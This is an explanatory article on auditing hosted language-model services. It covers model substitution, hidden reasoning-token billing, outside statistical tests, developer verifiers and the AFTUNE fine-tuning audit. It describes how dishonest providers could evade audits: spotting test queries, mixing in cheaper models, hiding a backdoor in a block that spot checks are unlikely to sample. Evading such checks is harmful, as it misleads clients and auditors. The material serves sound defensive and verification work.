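# Auditable hosted AI model services: whether existing clouds can support them, and what they cost providers

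## What a hosted model service would have to prove

A hosted model service runs or fine-tunes an AI model on the provider's machines and gives the client access only through an interface. Most large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, reach their users this way. Few organisations own the chips to run them, and the leading developers keep their models' weights (the billions of numbers that make up a trained model) secret. The client sends text and pays for text, but learns only from the provider which model answered and how much work it did.

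Several research groups have tried to replace the provider's word with evidence that an auditor (the client or a third party) can check. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say in *Trusting What You Cannot See* that such auditing is already practical. That depends on what the provider has to prove and who pays for it.

### From request to bill

A client's program sends the provider a prompt and the name of a model. A gateway checks the account and passes the request to a serving engine, which runs the model on specialised chips. The engine batches requests from different clients to keep the chips busy, and may reuse stored computation from earlier prompts with the same opening. The model produces its output in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The gateway returns the text with a token count, and the bill is essentially that count times a published price. *From Models to Services*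 (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) divides this arrangement into five layers. In an ordinary public service, the provider controls three of them: the supply of models, the engine, and the interface that meters use.

Much of the output never reaches the client. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and providers charge for those steps. In a typical case described in a reply on OpenAI's developer forum (*How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*), 3,000 hidden reasoning tokens and a 300-token answer are billed as about 3,300 output tokens. According to Anthropic's developer documentation (*Thinking*), the billed count does not match the tokens a client can see, and no setting returns the raw reasoning. In *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured four then-current OpenAI reasoning models and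 found between 25 and 46 hidden tokens for every visible one. Providers have honest reasons for hiding the reasoning, since it is long and messy and would help a competitor copy the model.

Often the seller is not the model's developer. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a market in which resellers and aggregators route requests among dozens of deployments, some of which run the same model at different precision. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers that 187 academic papers had relied on. It audited three of them and found evidence consistent with false claims about which model was being served at some of their endpoints.

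### Five separate claims

Most obviously, a provider would have to prove that it ran the model it sold. Serving a cheaper or different model instead is called model substitution. As examples, Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, lists switching to a smaller model under heavy load, skipping layers, shortening the context, reducing the reasoning budget, and reusing a stored answer to a similar earlier question. Each saves money, and none is noticeable in the text when done infrequently. The proof therefore has to cover how the model was run as well as which weights were used. According to *Ventor-QTest* (2026), the model name in a hosted service is currently only an assertion, with no cryptographic evidence behind it.

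Providers should make a separate claim about precision, because a quantized model can answer so much like the original that few users would notice. Quantization stores or computes a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. Proving precision also requires a well-defined reference, which is often missing. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) examined 198 published quantized models and found none whose metadata or documentation gave the full build details an outsider would need to check how the publisher made the file. Only 19 listed the release of the quantizing software.

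For fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a client's own examples, the service would have to prove how the model was trained. Jin and colleagues describe a client who pays for three passes over 100,000 examples but receives one pass over 50,000, a sixth of the work, and the resulting model is still good enough to pass a rough test. They also describe a dishonest employee who uses poisoned examples to add a backdoor, a behaviour that only a secret trigger phrase sets off, and then deletes those examples.

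The service would also have to prove that its token counts are correct. In July 2026 a developer posted on OpenAI's forum, under a title beginning *Gpt-5.6*, about a request for a single chess move. The response reported 466,818 output tokens, although it listed only 21,064 reasoning tokens and the move was four characters long. Other developers reproduced the mismatch. OpenAI's support staff escalated the report, and the thread records no confirmed cause. Nobody in the thread doubted which model had answered. The developers could raise the matter only because the response contained two numbers that disagreed. If the provider's figures had been wrong but consistent, the developers would have had much less evidence. *IMMACULATE* (2026) makes the general point that a misreported token count, unlike a substituted model, leaves no signal in the output.

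The last claim is about who could read the client's prompt, whether the provider kept it, and whether it reached anyone else. The provider must partly prove that something did not happen, which cannot be checked by inspecting the answer. Zhou and colleagues cite a late-2024 audit of 17 commercial providers that detected eight reusing stored prompts. Seven of the eight reused them across clients, which can let one client test guesses about another's prompt by timing the replies.

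### Why one proof does not stand in for another

Zhou and colleagues give service integrity a formal definition. Let M be the model the client contracted for and S whatever actually serves the request. For every request x in the agreed workload, two conditions must hold:

D(S(x), M(x)) ≤ ε and c(x) = π(τ(x))

These conditions require the provider to run the agreed model in the agreed way and bill for what the client used. S(x) and M(x) are the probabilities of each possible complete output, including hidden tokens, and D is an agreed measure of the distance between them. The allowance ε covers harmless numerical differences. τ(x) is the number of tokens the service consumed, π is the published price formula and c(x) is the amount charged. A provider breaks the first condition if it pads the hidden reasoning with filler, and the second if it generates the right tokens but reports too many.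 The model files must also execute no code beyond the declared computation.

Either condition can fail while the other holds, and existing systems tend to address only one. Zhou and colleagues note that CoIn, which checks counts of hidden tokens, cannot confirm that the contracted model generated them. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) surveys systems including InterSAGE, a proposal for signed records of how many tokens each software agent used. Such a record could be accurate even if the tokens came from a model the client never ordered.

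Fine-tuning fits the definition awkwardly because the client cannot observe the training that produces M. A provider might train the model correctly but serve the cheaper base model, or train it badly and faithfully serve the result. Jin and colleagues therefore insist on verifying both training and serving. The two conditions do not cover confidentiality, since an operator could serve the right model at the right price and still copy every prompt. Zhou and colleagues list confidentiality as a separate goal.

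### The means of proof

A commitment is a short fingerprint of some data, usually a hash, that makes any later change to the data detectable. If a provider publishes the hash of a weights file in January and an auditor receives a file in June with one number changed, its hash will not match the published one. But a provider can also commit to a bad model, so Jin and colleagues want the base model's hash published before any client signs a contract, when the provider cannot yet have tailored the model against that client.

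Confidential hardware, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE), is a set of processor features that encrypt a program's memory and keep the machine's operator from reading or changing it. For example, a technician who copies the protected memory of a running chat service gets only encrypted data.

Attestation is a hardware-signed statement of which code the hardware loaded. Before sending a medical record, a client's software can request the statement, compare it with a published hash, and refuse to connect if the two differ. Cai, Shi and colleagues point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) that the client then relies on the chip maker's integrity instead of the provider's honesty. Attestation also requires reference hashes for the weights and the serving software, and software that outsiders can inspect. Song objects that attestation ties the service to particular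 chips and leaves out Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium.

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that someone did a computation correctly without revealing its secret inputs. For example, a company could prove that a sealed set of accounts adds up to a declared total without opening them. For a model, the secret inputs are the weights. Song's proofs establish that the provider holds a record of computation that fits the committed model and produced this answer, within set tolerances. They do not establish which machine did the work, so they cannot show who else saw the prompt.

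Numerical nondeterminism complicates any check that relies on recomputation. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition affects the result. With three significant digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away, but adding the small numbers first gives 101. Different chips and serving software add numbers in different orders. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services hosting two open models, set to always pick the most likely next token, and the outputs never exactly matched those from the researchers' own machines. An auditor who required identical results would therefore wrongly fail honest providers. Allowing a margin of difference avoids this, but lets a dishonest provider make changes that stay within the margin.

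### The arithmetic of spot checks

Checking everything can cost as much as doing the work again, or more, so many schemes check a random sample. Suppose a fraction a of the work is false and the auditor checks n items at random. A single check misses with probability 1 − a, and all n miss with probability (1 − a)^n. The auditor therefore finds at least one false item with probability

1 − (1 − a)^n

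With a = 0.1 and n = 30, the chance of missing everything is 0.9^30, or about 4%, so the chance of detection is about 96%. The formula does not depend on the total amount of work, so thirty checks are as effective on a million requests as on a thousand. This favours large providers, although a client who wants assurance about its own requests needs a sample drawn from those. In a smaller example from Jin and colleagues, a provider has tampered with 10% of 1,000 blocks of computation, and a client who checks ten has about a 65% chance of detecting it.

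The number of random checks needed depends on how much of the work is false, which the provider chooses. A 95% chance of detection takes 29 checks if a tenth of the work is false, 299 if a hundredth is, and 2,995 if a thousandth is. Sampling is a good way to detect cheating meant to save money, because a provider has to falsify much of the work to save enough. But a backdoor confined to one block in 1,000 would escape a random sample of 30 blocks 97% of the time.

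The formula depends on two conditions. First, the provider must commit to all the work before learning which items the auditor will pick; otherwise it can do those items honestly and fake the rest. Second, a check must reliably detect a false item. If the check allows so much rounding error that it catches only half of the false items it examines, the 96% in the first example falls to 79%.

### Three kinds of cost

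Serving overhead is the extra time, computing or storage that producing evidence adds to every request or training step. Hashing intermediate results as the model runs is an example, and the provider bears this overhead even if nobody checks the evidence. Audit cost is what each check consumes, such as the computing used to recompute part of an answer inside confidential hardware, and it grows with n. Operating burden covers the hardware, software, staff and procedures that keep the mechanism working, much of which a provider has to pay for before the first audit.

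A low figure for one burden on the provider is a poor guide to the others. A provider can spend less on recording evidence by storing less of it, then spend more on reconstructing the missing parts when an auditor asks for them. Confidential hardware may slow a service only slightly but still require the provider to buy particular chips and publish software it would rather keep private.

### Who can act, and who has to

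These costs fall mainly on providers, because clients can do little alone. Zhou and colleagues classified 120 studies of hosted language models published between 2020 and 2026, of which 50 proposed defenses. None of the ten cryptographic or hardware mechanisms that protect against the provider works without the provider's cooperation.

Most research has addressed other questions. In the reviewers' sample, 44.2% of the studies dealt with whether models obey their rules, which includes work on jailbreaks and malicious instructions. Service integrity, availability and cost, and accountability together made up 13.3%, or 16 studies, and only seven of those concerned service integrity. The reviewers tried to collect everything on the neglected topics but only representative work on rule-following, so the imbalance in the whole field is probably larger. Their searches stopped in June 2026 and missed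 the systems that appeared that autumn.

Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of standards and laws, including the EU AI Act, the risk framework from NIST, the US standards institute, and China's rules for generative AI services. Several address malicious model files, but none requires providers to give customers a way to check which model answered them or whether the token count on the bill is right. A provider that offers such proof therefore does so by choice or because a client has negotiated for it.

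Of the 20 defenses against the provider, clients can adopt six on their own. Five disguise sensitive words in a prompt before it leaves the client's machine. The sixth, model equality testing, compares a service's answers with samples from a reference copy of the model, but clients cannot use it to check a bill.

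## Testing a service from outside, without the provider's help

A client can audit a service by sending it questions and judging the answers. The provider need not cooperate or even know, so the audit adds no serving overhead or operating burden, and the auditor pays the ordinary price for the queries. However, a language model normally picks each token at random from a weighted list of candidates, so the same model can answer the same prompt differently each time. An auditor therefore can't draw a conclusion from a single odd answer and has to compare many answers from the service with many from a genuine copy of the model.

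### Comparing two samples of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a two-sample test, a standard statistical procedure for deciding whether two sets of data come from the same source. In the main experiments, the auditor uses 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a Wikipedia snippet. The auditor collects 250 answers from the service, about ten per prompt, and another 250 from the published weights running on a trusted machine. Each answer is at most 50 tokens long.

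The auditor then scores pairs of answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which both have the same token, and combines three averages:

distance = (average score within the reference) + (average score within the service) − 2 × (average score between the two)

If both sets come from the same model, the three averages are about equal and the distance is near zero. If answers from the same source agree at 12 positions on average, but answers from different sources agree at only 10, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 10) = 4. To test whether chance could produce a distance of 4, the auditor mixes all the answers to each prompt, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the distance, repeating this a thousand times. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled distances, the service fails. At that threshold, an honest service fails about one audit in twenty.

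A test's power is its chance of flagging a service that differs. Gao and colleagues measured a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions of five open models. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets a provider recognise its own text.) Power was much lower when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. Replacing the whole model was easier to detect. Among 13 models, the test detected every swap every time except within the Llama family, where it detected the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in place of the 70-billion one about 75% of the time.

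In summer 2024 the researchers tested 31 hosted versions of Meta's Llama models at nine companies. Because running these models at 16 bits was accepted practice, a version failed only if its answers differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit reference. Eleven failed. The most expensive audit cost 93 cents. Every version at Perplexity failed, and one was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model. Together AI's versions all passed; the paper discloses that Liang co-founded that company. The test could not show why a version failed, and only two of the nine companies had disclosed any optimisation that alters answers.

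An auditor can also use the service's earlier answers as the reference. This works even if the model's weights are secret. It shows whether the service has changed since then, but not whether it was running the right model to begin with.

### A provider that tries to pass

Cai and colleagues tested the main detection methods against four tactics that a provider expecting an audit could use: running a quantized copy, sending only some requests to the cheaper model, recognising well-known test questions and answering those with the advertised model, and withholding technical details that would help an auditor.

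Classifiers trained on 10,000 text samples per model version could not tell full-precision answers from 8-bit ones. Their accuracy stayed between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than guessing. Earlier researchers had used the same kind of classifier to tell different models apart about 98% of the time, so quantization seems to leave a model's style intact. Asking the model what it was did not help either. Its answers gave at most a family name and a developer, and a hidden instruction usually made it claim to be Llama.

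Benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers, were little better for large models. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a test of general knowledge, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%. The 8-bit copy scored higher on graduate-level science questions. A provider can also send any question it recognises from a published benchmark to the genuine model. It can blame a poor score on its temperature setting, which controls how random the answers are, if it keeps that setting secret.

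Model equality testing did worse than the 2024 median suggests, partly because that median also covered cruder changes such as 4-bit copies and watermarks. With smaller models, the test detected 8-bit copies less than 20% of the time, even when the provider used the copy for every request. With larger models, it worked until the provider began mixing answers from the original and the copy. When only a fifth of the answers came from the 8-bit copy, the detection rate fell to about 5%, the rate at which the test flags an honest service.

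Log probabilities, the numerical scores a model assigns to candidate tokens, carry much more information than the chosen words. Cai and colleagues found that using them was the strongest software method, sensitive even to quantization. But the scores for an unchanged model also differed between two types of Nvidia chip and between serving programs, so the auditor again has to allow a margin for error and can miss a subtle change within it. The method also depends on what the provider reveals. Of the eleven providers Cai and colleagues listed in March 2025, four returned no log probabilities and none returned more than the top 20 candidates. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software method reliably catches a determined provider, and suggested confidential hardware as the remedy.

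Newer tests are better at detecting providers that send only some requests to a different model. *API-TAIL* (2026) first adjusts for ordinary differences between deployments by fitting an effective temperature, then counts the answers that still look unusual for the model. When a provider substituted another model on 10% of requests, the method's power, or chance of detecting the substitution, was at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings. It flagged each of 26 honest services no more than 6.9% of the time. Model equality testing, recalibrated to tolerate the same ordinary differences, had no power against 10% substitution with 200 requests. Quantization is still harder to detect. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), whether tests could detect a 4-bit copy depended on the model and the prompts.

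Even with better statistics, outside tests have a basic weakness because the provider sees each query before deciding how to answer it. This is not a problem when an auditor checks work the provider has already committed to. Sina's *你花钱买的AI模型，真的是你以为的那个模型吗* (2026), a Chinese news article about the *Ventor-QTest* research from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, describes a provider that screens incoming requests and sends only suspected audits to the genuine model. Secret test questions help until they leak or the provider reconstructs them. According to the article, the researchers concede that no outside test, including their own, fully solves this problem.

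### Honest providers that fail

Outside testing can still lead to false accusations against honest providers. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentProv* that this often happens with text-based tests because providers add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the client's text. They added three different system prompts to five open models without changing the weights. The prompts ranged from a single space to about 50 tokens of customer-service instructions. Model equality testing wrongly reported a different model in 10 of the 15 combinations. The single space was enough to cause this error for three of the five models.

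A second text test, the rank-based uniformity test, was wrong in eight of the 15. As *DiFR* (2025) explains, the test takes one answer per prompt from the service and typically 100 from a local reference copy, then ranks the service's answer among them by the reference model's probabilities. Over many prompts, an honest service's ranks should be evenly spread.

These conditions are common. Wang and colleagues scanned 75 services on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, and found that 44% departed from the model's official prompt format, including some that added hidden system prompts.

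Their alternative compares tool calls instead of text. Tool calls are the structured requests a model sends to another program, for instance to book a meeting. Text tests don't work when a service returns only the tool call and drops the accompanying text. The auditor offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendar programs, in random order, and records which one the model picks. Training gives models stable patterns in these choices. Repeating 20 choices 50 times each takes 1,000 queries and costs less than a dollar. A shuffling test like the one described above then compares the picks with those from a reference copy. The method distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 open models, and raised one false alarm in the 15 system-prompt cases.

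On nine commercial services, model equality testing accepted one as genuine and AgentProv accepted seven. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside those companies knows what they were running, so the difference does not show that model equality testing wrongly rejected six. A test designed to ignore system prompts may also miss a hidden prompt that changes the answers enough to breach service integrity.

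AgentProv can also miss a provider that mixes in a cheaper model. In one simulated fraud, a provider selling GPT-5.4 passed the test while serving GPT-5.4-mini for 60% of requests. That provider would keep more than half of the possible saving, though Wang and colleagues see the result as a limit on what a cheating provider can gain.

### Checks by the models' developers

A model's developer has reason to test the companies that host its open models, since their mistakes damage its reputation. The Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi models and also sells access to the models. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each host and checks whether the model calls a tool in the same cases as it does on Moonshot's own service. The F1 score falls with both missed and unnecessary calls.

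In Moonshot's repeated tests of Kimi K2 Thinking, its own service averaged only 76% because the model's choices are partly random. Moonshot therefore set the pass mark at 73%. In November 2025, two of 13 outside deployments fell below it, at 72.2% and 68.1%. The verifier also measures the share of tool calls with a valid format, which was 100% for Moonshot's service and Fireworks, an outside host, and 83% for the lowest-scoring host.

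A host can score poorly without cheating. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to run the genuine Kimi K2 weights on vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program. The first run produced 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's service, mainly because vLLM dropped a setting and prompts therefore lacked the marker that tells the model to begin its reply. After the engineer and Moonshot fixed this and a second formatting fault, the number rose to 1,007. Even then, 24% of the tool calls were invalid because vLLM lacked a component that Moonshot's service uses to block calls to undeclared tools. The verifier therefore partly measures the software around the model.

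Moonshot has since replaced the verifier with a broader one. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces a significant share of users' complaints about benchmark scores to hosts that used the wrong sampling settings. The new version has six checks, including a mathematics test with very long answers, which exposes quantization damage that short tests miss. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each, much more computing than a thousand short queries require. Moonshot also lets hosts test their systems before a model's release, and plans a public leaderboard.

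This arrangement works well for finding faults that hosts want to fix. It is weaker against deliberate cheating, because Moonshot has published half of the original tool-call test set and a host could recognise those requests. Moonshot also competes for customers with the companies it ranks.

### Resellers and models with secret weights

The worst results in 2026 came from unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* used fingerprinting, which compares a service's answers to probing questions with stored profiles of known models. Of 24 model offerings from three resellers, 11 failed. Two resellers sold a "GPT-5" whose answers most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model, and one of them charged the full official price. In a controlled trial where the researchers knew which model was answering, fingerprinting missed 5% of substitutions and model equality testing missed 18.7%.

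Passing the fingerprint test did not guarantee the same quality. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched its fingerprint at all three resellers, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% there, compared with 83.8% on Google's own service. The researchers suspect that the resellers had switched off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money, but they could not confirm this from outside.

Services from established cloud companies also differ from the official ones. The Tencent researchers sent 12 prompts, 50 times each, to an official service and six other hosts, including Alibaba Cloud and Baidu. Sina reports that the official service matched its own reference almost exactly, while all six others differed by more than chance would explain. The cause could have been quantization, different sampling settings or something harmless.

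An auditor checking a reseller of a closed model such as GPT-5 has no weights to run, so the auditor compares the reseller's service with the developer's official one. *KBF* (2026) does this with questions near the limits of the model's knowledge. In another such comparison, Wang and colleagues found that nine OpenAI models sold through OpenRouter all matched OpenAI's own service. But this method assumes that the official service is genuine. If OpenAI served a cheaper model under the GPT-5 name from the first day, a reseller of that model would still pass. Outsiders could notice a later change, or disappointing answers, but they have no independent copy of GPT-5 for comparison.

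Without the provider's help, a client can check the charge for a model's visible answer but not for its hidden reasoning. A client who has the model's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, can count the tokens in the answer and compare the total with the number the provider reported. Wang and colleagues found hidden system prompts by making the same comparison for their own messages.

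## Recording and spot-checking fine-tuning: AFTUNE

AFTUNE, a system for auditing fine-tuning and serving, requires the provider to commit to a record of all its work before it learns which parts the client will check. This gives the client much stronger evidence than an outside test can, but only if the provider agrees to keep the record and bear its cost.

Jin and colleagues, who designed AFTUNE, wrote in their March 2026 abstract that "trustworthy model services are achievable in today's cloud environments". That claim was about commercial clouds in general, but they had tested AFTUNE on a single research platform. They dropped the sentence from a later version of the paper, where they claim only that AFTUNE adds modest overhead and makes auditing practical for clients. The newer claim is mostly about overhead, which they measured.

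### A training run as a grid

A language model is a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models in the AFTUNE experiments, has 32 main layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, transforms it with its own weights and passes the results, called activations, up to the next layer. To train the model, the provider sends a batch of examples up the stack and compares the model's predictions with the desired text. It then passes corrections, called gradients, back down. A rule called the optimizer uses the gradients to adjust the weights slightly. This is one training step, and a fine-tuning job may need thousands.

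Saving the results of every layer at every step would take an enormous amount of storage. AFTUNE instead groups neighbouring layers into layer blocks and consecutive steps into step blocks. Together, these divide the fine-tuning run into a grid. One cell, or block, might cover layers 5 to 8 during steps 17 to 24.

The work inside a block depends only on what crosses its edges. For example, an auditor can recalculate everything else in the block from the weights and the optimizer's stored values just before step 17, the activations that came up from layer 4 and the gradients that came down from layer 9. The provider therefore records only the edges. It records each edge between layer blocks once, because the activations leaving one block are the same ones that enter the next. With nine layer blocks, that means ten sets of activations and gradients per step instead of 18.

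A full copy of the weights takes up a lot of storage, so the provider can save one less often. Under the default settings, a step block lasts eight steps, and the provider saves the weights at every eighth step block, or once in 64 steps. If the client later picks a block between two saved copies, the provider goes back to the earlier copy and repeats the training from there. The repeat must match the original bit for bit, or the hashes will not agree. The provider therefore still needs a consistent hardware and software set-up, and every operation involved must give the same result each time. Some operations in DINOv2-Giant, a vision model, do not, so Jin and colleagues put the layers containing them in separate blocks and saved those layers' weights at every step-block boundary.

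### Hashing on the GPU

The provider hashes everything it records and sends the hashes to the client. Ordinary hashing processes data in sequence, which would delay training when a single array contains millions of numbers. AFTUNE instead splits each array into chunks (4,096 numbers each for the language models), and the GPU, which also does the training, hashes many chunks at once. The CPU then hashes the list of chunk hashes into a single hash that still depends on every number in the array.

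The best chunk size for hashing differs between GPUs and CPUs. For Llama-3.1-8B, the GPU was fastest with about 3,072 numbers per chunk, since larger chunks leave it with too few to process in parallel. A CPU, which repeats the hashing during an audit, gets faster as the chunks grow. Both must use the same chunk size to produce the same hash, so the provider has to balance training time against audit time.

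### Replaying a block in an enclave

Once the client holds the hashes, it can name any block to check. The provider loads the recorded data for that block into an enclave, the protected memory of a CPU with confidential hardware. The client uses attestation to confirm that the enclave contains the agreed checking program. The program reports only whether the block passed, so AFTUNE can audit a developer's secret model without revealing the weights to the client.

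The program first checks the recorded data against the hashes the client already holds. It then repeats the block's calculations, including the changes to the weights, and compares its own results with the recorded ones. A CPU and a GPU round differently, so the program accepts a small relative error:

‖ŷ − y‖ / ‖y‖ ≤ τ

Here y is the recorded list of numbers, ŷ is the recalculated one, and the bars stand for a list's length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). If the provider recorded (3, 4) and the enclave calculates (3, 4.01), the difference has length 0.01, the record has length 5, and the error is 0.002. The block passes if the error is at most the tolerance τ.

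Jin and colleagues use CPU enclaves because the major clouds already offer them, while confidential features on GPUs and other accelerators are less consistent. These enclaves are small and slow. Theirs had 16 GB of memory, too little to train either of the language models they tested. Training ViT-Large, a small vision model, took 210.7 seconds entirely inside an enclave and 6.8 seconds on an ordinary GPU. Confidential GPUs are much faster than enclaves. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a slowdown of about 10–13% when they trained models in confidential mode on eight Nvidia B200 chips.

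### Tracing the record back to the base model

The provider calculates the hashes itself, so it could commit to false data from the start. *TensorCommitments* (2026), which describes a similar scheme for inference (running a finished model), raises the same concern.

AFTUNE deals with this through the edges that neighbouring blocks share. Suppose a provider skips steps 17 to 24 and makes up the weights for step 25. An enclave that replays a block from those steps will start from the recorded weights at step 17 and arrive at weights that differ from the made-up ones. The provider could alter the weights at step 17 to hide this, but those are also the final weights of the previous block, so that block would then fail when replayed. The provider can keep moving the mismatch to earlier blocks, but only as far back as the base model, whose published hash the provider cannot change.

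The same reasoning applies in the grid's other direction. The activations entering a block must match those leaving the block below, all the way down to the client's examples, and the gradients must match all the way up to the desired answers. The client supplied both the examples and the answers, so it can hash them itself. A dishonest provider must therefore have at least one false block somewhere in the grid, though it can choose where.

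A training audit without these links has a serious gap. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) describe a system for scientists that also replays random segments of a training run. They acknowledge that their protocol does not yet require the segments to be linked, so a researcher could commit to one run and submit the model from another. AFTUNE also hashes the last recorded weights, so the client can later check that the provider is serving the model it trained.

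If nobody checks the false block, however, the model stays corrupted, and checking later blocks won't reveal it. Those blocks start from the false block's recorded results, so they will pass replay if the provider computed them honestly. The client's protection therefore depends on how many blocks it checks and which ones.

### What recording costs during training

Jin and colleagues tested AFTUNE on two language models and two vision models, with training on Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 GPUs and enclaves on Intel Xeon processors. They trained the language models on mental health conversations in batches of 16. Recording lengthened training by 11–28% for Qwen3-14B and by 18–36% for Llama-3.1-8B, depending on block size. In the March version, they measured an increase of 14–32% for an older model, Qwen2.5-14B.

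Training Llama-3.1-8B on 2,048 examples with SGD, a simple optimizer, takes 62.8 seconds without AFTUNE. The table shows the overhead Jin and colleagues measured when recording training on the same number of examples. Each percentage compares a method with recording to the same method without it.

| Method and block size | Extra training time | Data stored | Preparation per block, worst case | Replay per block |
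|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, 2 layers × 4 steps | 36% | 201 GB | 7.3 s | 21.0 s |
| SGD, 4 layers × 8 steps | 21% | 146 GB | 15.1 s | 48.2 s |
| SGD, 4 layers × 16 steps | 18% | 131 GB | 24.5 s | 76.2 s |
| AdamW, 4 layers × 8 steps | 33% | 207 GB | 22.4 s | 83.0 s |
| LoRA, 4 layers × 8 steps | 16% | 115 GB | 14.2 s | 34.2 s |

Larger blocks have fewer edges, so they require less hashing and storage, but they take longer to replay. Hashing accounts for most of the added training time, because the GPU stops training while it hashes. The percentage slowdown shrinks as models grow, which is the best evidence that AFTUNE might suit models larger than those tested. In the March version, training slowed by 25% to 83% for the two vision models, which are much smaller.

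The AdamW row matters more to most providers than the SGD rows because AdamW is the usual optimizer for language models. It keeps two extra numbers for every weight, which the provider also has to hash and save, and this raises the extra training time from 21% to 33%. Jin and colleagues have no AdamW figure for their larger language model, Qwen2.5-14B, because training it with AdamW did not fit in the GPU's memory.

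LoRA fine-tunes a model more cheaply by leaving the original weights alone and training small additional matrices. Recording added 16–17% to LoRA training for Llama and 14–15% for Qwen2.5-14B. Compared with full fine-tuning, the provider saves time because it has far fewer weights to hash, but it stores nearly as much data because the activations and gradients are just as large. Cryptographic proof is also closer to practical use for LoRA than for other kinds of fine-tuning. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) presents a system based on zero-knowledge proofs as already feasible for LoRA and similar methods.

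### What an audit costs

The second row of the table, for example, uses blocks of four layers by eight steps. Training on 2,048 examples in batches of 16 takes 128 steps, or 16 step blocks. Llama's 32 main layers make eight layer blocks, and the stages that turn text into numbers and back probably make a ninth. That gives a grid of 9 × 16 = 144 blocks.

If a provider skips a quarter of the steps, 36 of these blocks are false and 108 are genuine. The chance that seven random checks all land on genuine blocks is

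108/144 × 107/143 × 106/142 × … × 102/138 ≈ 0.127

The client detects the fraud 87.3% of the time, or 99.3% if the provider skips half the steps. These rates exactly match the two that Jin and colleagues report for skipped steps, so their grid must have had about 144 blocks, with the client checking about one in twenty.

Experiments on real training runs have produced similar results. Nguyen and colleagues faked part of the training of small neural networks, then replayed ten randomly chosen segments of each run. When a tenth of the run was fake, sampling theory predicted that at most 35% of the frauds would pass, and between 31% and 49% did. In nearly all of the worst cases, the sample had missed the fake segments. No frauds passed when half the run was fake.

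Each check of the Llama job takes 48.2 seconds of enclave time, so seven checks take about 337 seconds, more than five times as long as the original training. Checking all 144 blocks takes about 6,900 seconds, or 110 times as long as the training. The checks run on a CPU, which is much cheaper to run than a GPU, and they can run in parallel on several machines.

Preparing the blocks is a separate step that uses the GPU, because the provider has to repeat part of the training. Each block takes up to 15.1 seconds, so preparing seven could take 106 seconds. The entire job took 76 seconds with recording on, so in that case rerunning the whole job would be faster.

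These figures look bad because the job is tiny. In Jin and colleagues' example, the client orders three passes over 100,000 training examples, so the provider has to process 300,000. At the speed measured for Llama, the training takes a little over two and a half hours, and recording adds about 32 minutes. Seven checks still take about 337 seconds and are about as effective as before. The provider in the example does only a sixth of the work, and two random checks would catch this 97% of the time.

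For a job of realistic size, spot checks add little overhead. Most of the overhead comes from recording, which the provider does on every job, including those that no client audits.

### Twenty-one terabytes for one job

The small Llama job produced 146 GB of recorded data. Scaled up to 300,000 examples, it would produce about 21 TB, or about 30 TB with AdamW. A provider with a thousand such jobs awaiting audit would have to store at least 21 PB. Its storage also has to write data as fast as training produces it, and 146 GB in 76 seconds is nearly 2 GB per second for a single job.

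Saving the weights less often does not reduce storage much. The measurements at different intervals imply that one copy of Llama's weights takes about 15 GB. The small job kept two copies, or about 30 GB, and the remaining 116 GB were activations and gradients. The provider could record those at fewer layers, but then it would have to recalculate several neighbouring blocks for every one the client wanted to check. Jin and colleagues decided against this for training.

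The AFTUNE paper points out that the storage is temporary, since the provider can delete the data after the audit. The March version also suggests two ways to reduce it. One is to keep only the hashes and repeat the whole job if the client asks for an audit. This doubles the training cost of every audited job but adds little to the cost of the others, so it suits a provider whose clients seldom ask for audits. It also requires the provider to reproduce the entire run bit for bit, perhaps months later. An honest provider that had updated its software in the meantime might be unable to show that it did the job correctly.

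Alternatively, the client can choose blocks while the job is still running, and the provider can delete the rest as it goes. Nguyen and colleagues report that a version of this method cut the storage for saved weights by a factor of 5 to 17. They also note that if the client has promised a fixed number of checks, the provider can safely fake the rest of the job once those checks are used up. They suggest giving every segment the same independent chance of selection, so that the provider can't predict later choices from earlier ones. Early deletion also means that if the client's model starts behaving oddly after a month of use, most of the evidence will be gone.

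### Small changes to the weights

Random checks are much less likely to catch a backdoor, which may need only one false block. Seven checks among 144 blocks will find that block 4.9% of the time. The chance falls to about 1 in 3,000 in the job with 300,000 examples, which has about 21,000 blocks.

Jin and colleagues reply that the client can choose which blocks to check rather than pick them at random. Poisoned examples enter the model at the lowest layer block, so a client worried about them can check that block throughout the job to confirm that the block's inputs match the examples the client supplied. In the small Llama job, this takes 16 checks and about 13 minutes of enclave time. In the large one, it takes about 2,300 checks and 31 hours, although 30 enclaves in parallel could finish in about an hour. The provider would also have to repeat nearly all of the training to prepare the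 blocks.

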